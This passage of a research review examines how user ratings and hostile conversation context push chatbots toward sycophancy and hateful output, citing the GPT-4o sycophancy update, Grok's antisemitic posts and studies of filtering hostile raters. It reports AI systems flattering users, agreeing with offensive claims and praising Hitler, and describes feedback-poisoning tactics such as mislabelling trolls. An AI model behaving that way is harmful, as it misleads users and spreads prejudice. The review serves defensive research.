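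Xu and colleagues also compared reward models trained on different ratings, testing how accurately they labelled replies good or bad on examples where three crowdworkers had agreed. A model trained on 94,428 raw user reactions got 80.7% right, and removing unreliable raters raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on only 22,928 judgements from paid annotators got 88.8%, though the comparison somewhat favours the paid annotators because crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers. The gap was wider on a separate test of telling safe messages from unsafe ones, where the model trained on user reactions scored 79.4% and the one trained on paid annotators' judgements scored 90.4%.

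In general conversation, a reward model trained only on users' reactions worked nearly as well as one that also learned from paid annotators and safety data. When the researchers used the first model to sort BlenderBot's training examples, 89.5% of the resulting chatbot's replies counted as good, against 90.4% with the second. Relying on users' reactions alone worked much worse on the safety test, which is closer to the situation in which a chatbot has to object. Looking only at the average for general conversation could therefore lead a developer to undervalue paid annotators.

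Even rare insincere ratings can matter. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's ratings can make lasting changes to a model for everyone.

### Ratings in Meta AI and ChatGPT

Meta's experiment with hearts is more direct evidence, because the company trained a large chatbot on the ratings and tested it on the public. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, since users seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the ratings with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so the researchers left most of the ratings in and used a separate safety reward model to compensate.

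Three versions of the chatbot were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with different weights on hearts: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Both versions scored worse on safety than the version with a weight of 0. Their tone became more "bubbly", and too much training on hearts led to repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

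People may rate refusals and objections differently, because a refusal withholds something the user asked for, while an objection criticises something the user said. But the mechanism is the same as in the invented example. Users gave fewer rewards to a reply they didn't want, and the reward model learned the pattern even though nobody had set out to weaken the chatbot's safety.

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

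OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave a fuller account. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with other changes, including the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but called this an early assessment. The case is good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a major product, but because several things changed at once, it doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

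The update passed testing partly because the tests, like the training, relied in part on users' ratings. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small live trial, whose measures included thumbs up and thumbs down, indicated that users liked the new model. If users tend to reward agreement, a trial that counts their ratings will favour an overly agreeable chatbot. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch and promised to add one.

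### Where sycophancy enters training

Sycophancy can arise within a single conversation without any change to the model's weights, and ratings are only one of its sources in training. Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score sycophantic replies higher than corrections. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. The replies that endorsed the error scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

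The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement on prompts where agreement scored higher, and more corrections on the others. The same process can make a chatbot more likely to correct some errors and less likely to correct others. The experiment dealt with factual mistakes, and reward models may well score objections to prejudice differently.

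Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a user's false claim. In the invented example, the penalty would be 1.25, the gap between the two rewards, and objections would stay at 80%. Detecting agreement is difficult because a reply can endorse a claim by leaving its premise unchallenged, which software may struggle to distinguish from neutrality. The researchers proved that the correction is the smallest possible but did not train a chatbot with it.

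Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that people simply prefer flattery. Across all claims, valid and invalid, the margin in favour of the more agreeable reply was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement in general, even though people were rewarding agreement with true claims.

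Replacing the human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for "social harmony" favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", which would penalise a countering design for challenging prejudiced claims. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with judges that followed these instructions. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions stressed the opposite of each value. The effect is small, and when the researchers chose 20 values at random instead, it went in both directions.

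Some of a model's tendency to give way to users is present before any training on preferences. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development, from early training to release. In one scenario, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. The researchers wrote a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" into the conversation as the model's own answer, and a user then disagreed with it. They measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark.

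Most model families already gave way to users who disagreed before the later stages of training, which include training on preferences. Those stages raised or lowered the rate, typically by about 11 percentage points. They had much more influence on which questions a model gave way on, and models with the same starting point but different later training gave way on different questions. In the peanut case, the chance that one of them, Hermes-3, would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when the user disagreed. Similarly, a chatbot that rarely gives way on average could still give way often on remarks about one group, so a developer would need to test remarks about several groups separately after each round of training.

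### How people judge refusals and partial answers

Few studies have measured how users rate objections to their own prejudice, so the nearest evidence concerns refusals. Pasch (2025), whose results Kireyev (2026) cites in *RAW*, analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their comparisons, against 36% for other replies. This is a gap of about 1.9 in log-odds, larger than the 1.25 in the invented example. The invented gap therefore doesn't look exaggerated, although votes between two models are not the same as likes.

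The wording of a refusal matters a good deal. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge 3,840 replies to questions that could be innocent or harmful. One question asked for classic jokes. Some participants imagined they were compiling a light-hearted book, and others imagined they wanted to adapt the jokes to offend people. The replies ranged from full compliance to a flat "I can't answer that."

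Participants liked full compliance best and flat refusal least, and their assigned motive made little difference overall. Of the replies that held something back, they preferred partial compliance, which gives general information without the specifics and without stating a refusal. It lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as flat refusal did. The participants were Americans playing a role who saw single prewritten replies, so users with real grudges might react differently.

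This preference could weaken a countering design. The nearest equivalent of partial compliance would be a vague, friendly reply that neither endorses nor criticises the remark about immigrants. If users rate such replies well, training on their ratings could make a chatbot that objects avoid the subject instead, even if it never agrees with the remark. Existing reward models might counteract this. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, along with GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of refusing. When the user's motive was malicious, several ranked flat refusal first.

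Users don't always want agreement. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Many people found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, tested the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas or told it to be more critical. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out affirming replies. People who post about flattery are not typical users, and disliking compliments on a business plan is different from welcoming criticism of one's prejudice. Still, the posts are a reason to measure how users rate objections instead of assuming that the ratings will always be low.

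Kireyev uses ordinary conversation logs, rather than an experiment, to estimate how a refusal affects users. Because chatbot replies are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, and the method compares what users do next. Kireyev applied it to 15 models and got 13 precise estimates, some of them for the same model on different sets of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

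Sending another message is an imperfect sign of approval. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the estimated effect was the opposite, with refusals prolonging conversations, apparently because persistent users kept retrying the refused request. A developer who rewarded continued conversation could therefore reward arguments. But the method costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations and would work for any feature of a reply that varies by chance. If a chatbot objects to a prejudiced remark 80% of the time, its logs already contain the 20% of cases in which it didn't object, which can be used for comparison.

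## How hostile language changes replies within a conversation

A hostile message can change the chatbot's next reply without any retraining or ratings, because the message becomes part of the context *c*. Replies to other users do not change unless the message also enters their contexts, for instance through a public thread.

### How a model with fixed weights takes up a user's tone and views

A language model learns by predicting text, and in text that people wrote, insults tend to follow insults. A model that predicts well must therefore expect a ruder reply after a rude message. Roughly,

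*p*(rude reply | *c*) = *p*(hostile | *c*) × *p*(rude reply | hostile) + *p*(civil | *c*) × *p*(rude reply | civil)

where "hostile" and "civil" are the kinds of conversation that the text so far might belong to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of conversations are hostile, and that 30% of replies are rude in hostile conversations and 1% in civil ones. Before anyone has written a word, the chance of a rude reply is about 2.5%. The user then opens with an insult, as happens in 25% of hostile conversations and 0.5% of civil ones. The probability that the conversation is hostile jumps from 5% to about 72%, and the chance of a rude reply rises to about 22%. A real model doesn't do this sum explicitly, but training rewards predictions that come out much the same way.

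A user's views can also influence a reply. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a small set of attention heads that carry these views. Attention heads are model components that move information from one place in a text to another. Early in the computation, these heads bring the user's stated opinion to the last position before the reply, where it biases the model's retrieval of an answer. Switching them off substantially reduced agreement with the user and left factual accuracy largely intact. The same heads carried the opinion however the user phrased it, as long as the user stated it outright.

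Developers also train chatbots to follow instructions, so simply asking one to agree can work. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) describes a test in which researchers told a Mistral model to agree with the user, and a panel of other models judged its output more biased as a result. One judge flagged up to 90% of the agreeable replies on gender and race as biased. The developer can give this instruction too, usually in the system prompt, the text that the software places at the start of every context.

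The context may also contain text the current user didn't type, such as stored memory notes, web pages, or other people's posts when a chatbot replies in public. The model receives this text through the same channel as the user's messages, so a hateful post affects its predictions in the same way as a hateful message from the user.

### Early measurements

In the BlenderBot 3 trial, inappropriate replies were about four times as common in adversarial conversations as in standard ones (2.4% against 0.59%). Xu and colleagues report much smaller relative increases in other faults, with off-topic replies rising from 1.7% to 3.2% and nonsensical ones from 5.3% to 7.6%. A general decline in quality therefore does not fully explain the difference. At these rates, the adversarial minority of conversations produced about 62% of the inappropriate replies. These figures cover only replies that passed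 BlenderBot 3's safety classifier, and the model's unfiltered drafts were presumably worse.

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2022) sent chatbots single messages that people had already posted elsewhere, so they didn't have to sort conversations by their flagged messages. They sampled a million messages from 4chan's politics board and a million from Reddit. One chatbot was a small BlenderBot with 90 million weights, trained on friendly conversations, and the other was TwitterBot, with more than 700 million weights, trained on tweets. Google's Perspective tool scored every message and reply for toxicity from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.5 or higher counted as toxic.

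The published figures are shares of all message-reply pairs, which hides the effect because most messages were not toxic. Dividing them by the number of messages of each kind gives the rate of toxic replies:

| Source of the messages | BlenderBot, after toxic messages | BlenderBot, after other messages | TwitterBot, after toxic messages | TwitterBot, after other messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, politics board | 11.3% | 7.3% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
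| Reddit, politics | 6.5% | 1.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| Reddit, world news | 5.0% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| Reddit, funny posts | 4.3% | 0.6% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Reddit, films | 4.0% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 1.0% |

Toxic wording in messages from Reddit made a toxic reply roughly six to eight times as likely. The effect was smaller for messages from 4chan, mainly because the chatbots also gave many toxic replies to messages that scored as harmless. Many of the harmless-scoring messages that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot concerned race, gender or politics. Some were probably prejudiced without containing an offensive word, and a filter that looks for toxic wording would have let those through.

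A reply that isn't itself toxic can also do harm by agreeing with an offensive comment. Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, had crowdworkers label 2,000 Reddit threads for offensive comments and for agreement between comments. People agreed with 41.6% of the offensive comments they replied to and only 12.9% of the safe ones. The researchers suspect that Reddit users who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, which would leave most of their disagreement out of the data for models trained on such threads. Two models of the time, DialoGPT and GPT-3, were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

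The researchers then had people judge replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. BlenderBot wrote offensive replies in 13.6% of them, about half DialoGPT's 26.0%. But it agreed with the offensive comment more often (26.0% against 21.2%), typically with an opening such as "I know right?" A developer who counted only insults would have seen an improvement and missed that politeness training had made BlenderBot more agreeable to people saying offensive things.

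### Grok in July 2025

All of those chatbots are obsolete, but Grok, a much larger system from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in a similar way in 2025. Users on X, formerly Twitter, call Grok into public threads by typing its name, often to check a contested claim or settle an argument (*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, 2026). The posts it is answering become part of its context.

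Two changes to Grok's instructions preceded the incident. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI updated Grok's published system prompt. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the new version included an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, a software update restored instructions that xAI had retired.

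The next day Grok called itself "MechaHitler". It singled out an account with the surname Steinberg, added "every damn time", and explained the phrase with stereotypes about Jews when users asked about it. Under a post by the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, someone asked which historical figure was best suited to "deal with this problem", meaning Jews. Grok accepted the premise and named Hitler. NPR also reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

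xAI disabled Grok on X at 3:13 pm on 8 July, just over 16 hours after the update and about as long as Tay had lasted. The company apologised late that Friday, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported. A Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces the company's technical account. It attributes the behaviour to the added instructions and not to the underlying language model. xAI's engineers had tested the instructions piece by piece and blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

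According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its own values and to build on whatever earlier posts in a thread contained, including hate speech, when it should have refused. Language models already tend to match the tone of earlier text because they are trained to predict what comes next, and an instruction to match a thread's tone strengthens that tendency.

xAI deleted the added instructions and the old code that had brought them back, and it had already taken the "politically incorrect" line out of the published prompt on 8 July. It also removed many of the posts, rebuilt the system around the bot, added monitoring, and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong.

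Outsiders can't fully check this explanation. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows xAI's prompts, quoted the three lines on his blog and later pointed out that the one about political correctness is not in the published prompt history. He also noted that xAI updated that history by hand, so it could differ from what Grok was running. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) also cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who said that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new. If some of those posts predate the night of 7 July, the update can't be the whole cause. Another possible cause is the published prompt line, which NPR had suggested before xAI gave its explanation.

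Short instructions clearly had a lot of influence on Grok, whichever lines were responsible. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times tests, xAI's updates had pushed Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July. Its answers still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination, so the system prompt did not override everything in the weights.

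The posts also came back to Grok through web search. Willison quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, a new version, had no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring Grok's answers to come from its own "independent analysis". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reported that Grok again posted offensive messages in August 2026, this time after users got it to repeat text from their profiles.

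### Contested opinions

Grok had instructions to match its users, but models without such instructions often do the same, partly because of what they have learned from ratings. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models on contested claims, for example that Israel's military response is justified. A model counted as sycophantic on a claim if its position moved with the user's. The median model was sycophantic on 50.0% of claims when the user asked for its opinion, and on 78.9% when the user argued for a side. A test that only asks chatbots for their opinions would therefore miss much of the problem, since people with strong prejudices are likely to argue for them.

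Two models resisted users' arguments much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on 5.3% of claims when asked and 7.9% when the user argued, and Kimi K2's rate fell from 31.6% to 23.7%. Haiku also took the side opposite the user's on 21.1% of claims during arguments. A chatbot that opposes whatever the user believes still lets the user determine its position, so this opposition isn't quite firmness.

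Replies also seem to depend on how extreme the user's view is. In experiments with eight models on moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer, *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that the models moved towards views near their own but stopped accommodating views beyond a certain distance, which differed from model to model. If prejudice works the same way, a chatbot might object to a call to deport every immigrant but go along with the milder remark that landlords are wise to avoid immigrants.

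The same experiments are relevant to public threads, where a chatbot may face several people at once. The more capable models resisted a majority but gave in to a unanimous group. One model even held its position more strongly when a single ally broke the consensus against it. The dilemmas had defensible answers on both sides, so the models may be harder to persuade on open bigotry. Still, these results are a reason to test a chatbot against groups as well as individuals.

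Agreement can also depend on the language of the conversation. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) looked for opinions that a model endorsed in exactly one language while staying neutral or disagreeing in all the others. Only five opinions showed this pattern in all three models tested. In three of the five, the language was Arabic, and the opinions mostly concerned abortion and religious identity. Five cases are too few to rank languages, but they show that testing only in English can miss agreement that appears in another language.

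A model may also resist a position that its developer tells it to take. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) analyses spoken conversations about feminism in which researchers told the model to argue either that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough. When arguing that feminism had gone too far, the model relied less on evidence, hedged more and engaged much less with users who disagreed. Sycophancy was consistently high but had no measurable link to whether users changed their minds.

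### Emotions and memories

A user's mood can weaken a model's criticism of the same text. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) used 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 stating opinions that the posters expected to be unpopular. Some of the opinions contained misinformation or sweeping generalisations. Seven models first commented on each post as if an unnamed third person had written it, then answered it as a message from the user.

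On the personal conflicts, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of the critical judgements they had made about the third person. On the opinions, they rarely switched from disagreement to full agreement, but they did move to partial agreement. Llama did so on 46.8% of the posts it had disagreed with, and GPT-4o on 13.2%. These gaps may be partly due to the set-up, because the first prompt asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post.

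In another comparison, the researchers kept the user's message identical and added a line to the system prompt about how the user had been feeling. On the personal conflicts, loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was affected most, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Claude's share changed little when the system prompt described the user's feelings, but it changed by 16.0 points when users themselves said they were distressed.

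Users' negative moods mostly made the models evasive about unpopular opinions. When the system prompt described the user as angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no position rose by 63.2 points. That figure rests on only a couple of dozen replies, because GPT-4o had initially disagreed with fewer than 40 of the posts. Distress had nearly the same effect, though. Claude's replies to the opinions barely changed. Users who voice prejudice are often angry, so a chatbot designed to counter them could end up changing the subject, as one designed for avoidance would. However, the experiment mentioned the user's anger only as background and did not direct it at the chatbot.

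Memory can have a similar effect over a longer period. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts from Reddit, with and without this history. They also tried a memory profile, a summary of the user like those commercial chatbots store.

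The profiles raised the rate of overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. For Llama 4 Scout, the full history raised the rate by 25%, but the profile did not raise it. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so some of the effect comes from the long context itself rather than from information about the user.

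The students also rated how well the models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. The match improved only when a model had correctly inferred those views from the history, and the gain was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. A user who complained about immigrants last week might today get an explanation of immigration that is more sympathetic to that view, without repeating the complaint. The study did not recruit people for being prejudiced, so the size of the effect on prejudiced users is unknown.

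### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

The obvious remedy, training a model not to give way, has a drawback because a chatbot that objects to prejudice will sometimes be wrong. For example, it might object to a sentence about immigrants that the user quoted only to rebut, and it should back down when the user explains this.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether training can separate giving in to a user from updating on evidence. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of factual and mathematical questions. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one. Before any extra training, the models abandoned between 17.1% (Qwen3) and 73.6% (Llama 3.2) of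 their correct answers on average. They corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers after reading the note, but only 40% to 56% when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion.

The researchers then trained each model to keep its correct answers under pressure. This worked in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The four exceptions all involved Qwen3, which had been the least likely to give way before training. In nine of the 12, the model also became less likely to accept evidence in at least one of the two forms. The worst case was Llama 3.1 on fact-checking questions. It gave way to pressure 32.9 points less often, but it also accepted the evidence 53.7 points less often, or 48.9 points less often when the user presented it.

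Training for both goals at once helped, but in seven of the 16 combinations the model still failed to improve on both. Ma and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that many of the same components inside the models were active both when a model yielded to pressure and when it accepted evidence. They tried to adjust one behaviour without the other, but the gains were modest and varied by model. The questions all had correct answers, so a valid correction was easy to define. But when a user disputes the chatbot's objection to a remark about immigrants, the developer first has to decide which of the user's replies should count as evidence and which as pressure.

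## Deciding which users to learn from

Before training on users' messages or ratings, a developer can try to separate hostile users from those who talk and give feedback in good faith. Software has to infer the difference from what people write and how they rate replies. A single odd rating may be a slip, so it helps to look for a pattern across many ratings from the same person. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes an example of hostile feedback from real chat logs, in which a user praised a chatbot for harmful replies.

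### The SafetyMix benchmark

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark for comparing ways of handling hostile users. Each simulated user supplies messages labelled safe or unsafe, and the aim is to train an accurate safety classifier on those labels. Crowdworkers had written and labelled the messages, and the researchers simulated hostile users by changing labels. Unlike the developer of a live chatbot, they therefore knew which labels were wrong.

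Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. In the main tests, half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were hostile. The standard hostile user sent ordinary messages and gave 80% of them the wrong label, which makes about 80 wrong labels in 200. Other hostile users labelled at random, marked everything safe, or marked everything unsafe.

Some hostile users sent subtly unsafe messages, such as ones with no swear words, which crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier. The hardest type to handle, the "gaslight troll", sent only such messages and labelled them all safe. For example, a gaslight troll might politely tell a chatbot that landlords should avoid immigrants, then label the remark safe.

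### Removing messages, users or both

The removal methods all begin with cross-validation. Software divides the messages into groups, trains a classifier on all but one group, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining group. It repeats this until every message has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on that message's label. If the user's label differs from the prediction, the label is suspect. The classifiers are trained on the same users' labels, so the method depends on enough of those labels being right.

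Removal by message deletes every message labeled suspect. Removal by user deletes all messages from anyone whose share of suspect labels exceeds a threshold. Combined removal deletes all messages from the worst users and only the suspect messages from everyone else, which suits users who are hostile only some of the time.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each message *x* a score and removes those below a threshold:

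score(*x*) = α*f*(*x*) + (1 − α)*g*(other messages by the same user)

Here *f* measures how well the classifier's prediction supports the user's label:

*f* = *yp* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *p*)

The label *y* is 0 if the user marked the message safe and 1 if unsafe, and *p* is the predicted probability that the message is unsafe. *g* is the average of *f* over the user's other messages, and α sets the weight of the message itself relative to those other messages.

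Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user marks a message safe and the classifier gives it a 60% chance of being unsafe. Then *f* = 0.4. With α = 0.5, the message scores 0.30 if the user's other messages average 0.2, and 0.65 if they average 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 removes the message in the first case and keeps it in the second. Setting α to 1 would ignore the user's history. (The paper's text says that α = 0 does this, which contradicts its own formula.)

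Trusting people with good records also gives hostile users a way to exploit the system. In the example, a user with an average of 0.9 can get any message marked safe past the threshold unless the classifier is more than 90% sure that it is unsafe. A hostile user could earn that trust by first sending harmless messages about recipes, though none of SafetyMix's simulated users tries this.

### How well removal worked

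The table gives the trained classifier's error rate, weighting safe and unsafe messages equally, so a classifier that called everything safe would score 50%.

| Hostile half of the users | No removal | By message | By user | Combined | Soft method | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Mislabel 80% of ordinary messages | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
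| Mislabel 80% of subtle messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Send only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Combined removal did best overall. Against standard hostile users, it cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% achieved with perfect removal. It caught 83% of the wrong labels, but only 54% of the messages it deleted had wrong labels. Since the set had about 80 wrong labels, this implies that it deleted roughly 120 of the 200 messages, including more than 50 with correct labels. A popular chatbot may have enough data to lose this many good messages, provided they don't come mainly from one group of users.

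When hostile users sent only subtle unsafe messages marked safe, every removal method increased the error rate. Soft bootstrapping, which keeps all the messages but blends the users' labels with the classifier's own predictions, left it unchanged at 21%. Ju and colleagues suspect that the methods failed partly because the training set had no correctly labelled examples of subtle unsafe messages. If a tenth of the helpers' messages were unsafe, as in the whole collection, the training set also held only about ten correctly labelled unsafe messages and a hundred mislabelled ones. A classifier trained on that could easily treat the helpers' correct labels as the suspect ones. This is a serious weakness for a chatbot that must deal with politely worded prejudice.

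Half is also a far higher share of hostile users than most chatbots face. In BlenderBot 3's public trial, 26% of conversations counted as adversarial. Removal helps less when fewer users are hostile, and when none were, the three stricter methods slightly raised the error rate.

The researchers then tried two methods on 527 real messages from that trial. These users hadn't labelled their messages, so the software used an existing safety classifier's score in place of *f*. The soft method found poor messages more accurately than judging each message alone. This supports the idea that people who misbehave tend to do so repeatedly, but the researchers did not train a chatbot on the messages that remained.

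### Raters who are reliably wrong

Deleting hostile users' labels can waste information. Someone who always labels safe messages unsafe and unsafe messages safe is as informative as a perfect helper, once the software detects the pattern and reverses the labels. To use such labels, Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, borrowed a method from automated essay marking, where several graders mark each essay and some are stricter than others.

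Several users label each message. Using only these labels, not the text, a statistical model sorts the messages into two clusters and estimates how often each user says "safe" in each cluster. Suppose that 90% of messages are safe and that one rater is wrong 95% of the time. If this rater marks a message safe, the odds that it is safe fall from 9:1 to about 0.47:1 (9 × 0.05/0.95), which is a probability of 32%. A "safe" label from someone who answers at random would leave the probability at 90%.

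Ilagan tested the method with simulated raters, five for each of 200 messages. It inferred the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of the raters were hostile, as long as they were consistently wrong. It failed when the raters mostly answered at random, and sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote. Organised attackers may therefore be easier to neutralise than bored users who click at random.

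The method requires much more from users. Each simulated rater labelled about 20 messages, five times as many as with one rater per message, and a real system would have to show people messages from strangers' conversations. The method also needs an outside assumption about which cluster is safe, because the same ratings could come from helpers if one set of labels is correct, or from hostile users if the opposite set is. Ilagan assumes that the larger cluster is safe. That is reasonable for a decent chatbot's replies in general, but less so for a batch of replies to abuse.

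Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, face the same ambiguity with preferences between two options. Their method learns a reward model and a trust value for each rater at the same time. The probability that rater *k* prefers option A to option B is

σ(*t*ₖ(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))

where *R* is the reward, *t*ₖ is the rater's trust value and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A positive *t*ₖ counts the rater's choices, a value near zero ignores them and a negative one reverses them. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who reversed every preference, the method found the right reward every time in 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three hostile ones, it found the opposite reward every time and reversed the reliable rater's choices.

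Hosseini and colleagues tested this method on simulated data and robot control, not chatbots. On a chatbot, a single trust value per person could miss the problem. A prejudiced user who rates recipes and homework help like everyone else would get a high value, so their thumbs down on replies that object to prejudice would count in full. If the software instead estimated trust only from ratings of replies to prejudiced remarks, most of the raters might be the people who made those remarks, and the software could reverse the ratings of the helpful users.

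### Limiting any one user's influence

A simpler precaution is to limit how much each person can contribute. Hillel and colleagues showed that one user's ratings can change a model for everyone. In their main tests, 200 of the 2,000 examples were malicious. A cap on examples per user would make it harder for one person to supply that many, though not for someone with many accounts.

Developers can also give more weight to people whose ratings seem reliable. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users two replies, one from a strong model and one from a weaker model. If a share μ of all people would prefer the strong model's reply, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

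1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

With μ = 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the better reply 90% of the time and a user choosing at random picks it 50% of the time, so a few dozen choices start to distinguish them. In tests with simulated users, dropping the least attentive fifth raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by one to six percentage points. The design is meant to detect careless users. Attentiveness can't fall below zero, so the software would classify a user who deliberately picks the worse reply as careless. It would not detect an attentive user who likes prejudiced replies.

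Related methods estimate raters' reliability from how much they agree with each other. *RE-PO* (2025) applied one such method to 227 real annotators, found most of them reliable, and gave less weight to the ratings of a substantial minority. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) similarly shrinks training updates from less reliable raters.

Weights of this kind may not stop someone who exaggerates on purpose. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the model trained by an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median instead of the average. Suppose ten users score an objection from −10 to 10. Eight honestly give it 2, and two who resent it give it −10.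 The average is −0.4, so training would discourage the objection, but the median is still 2.

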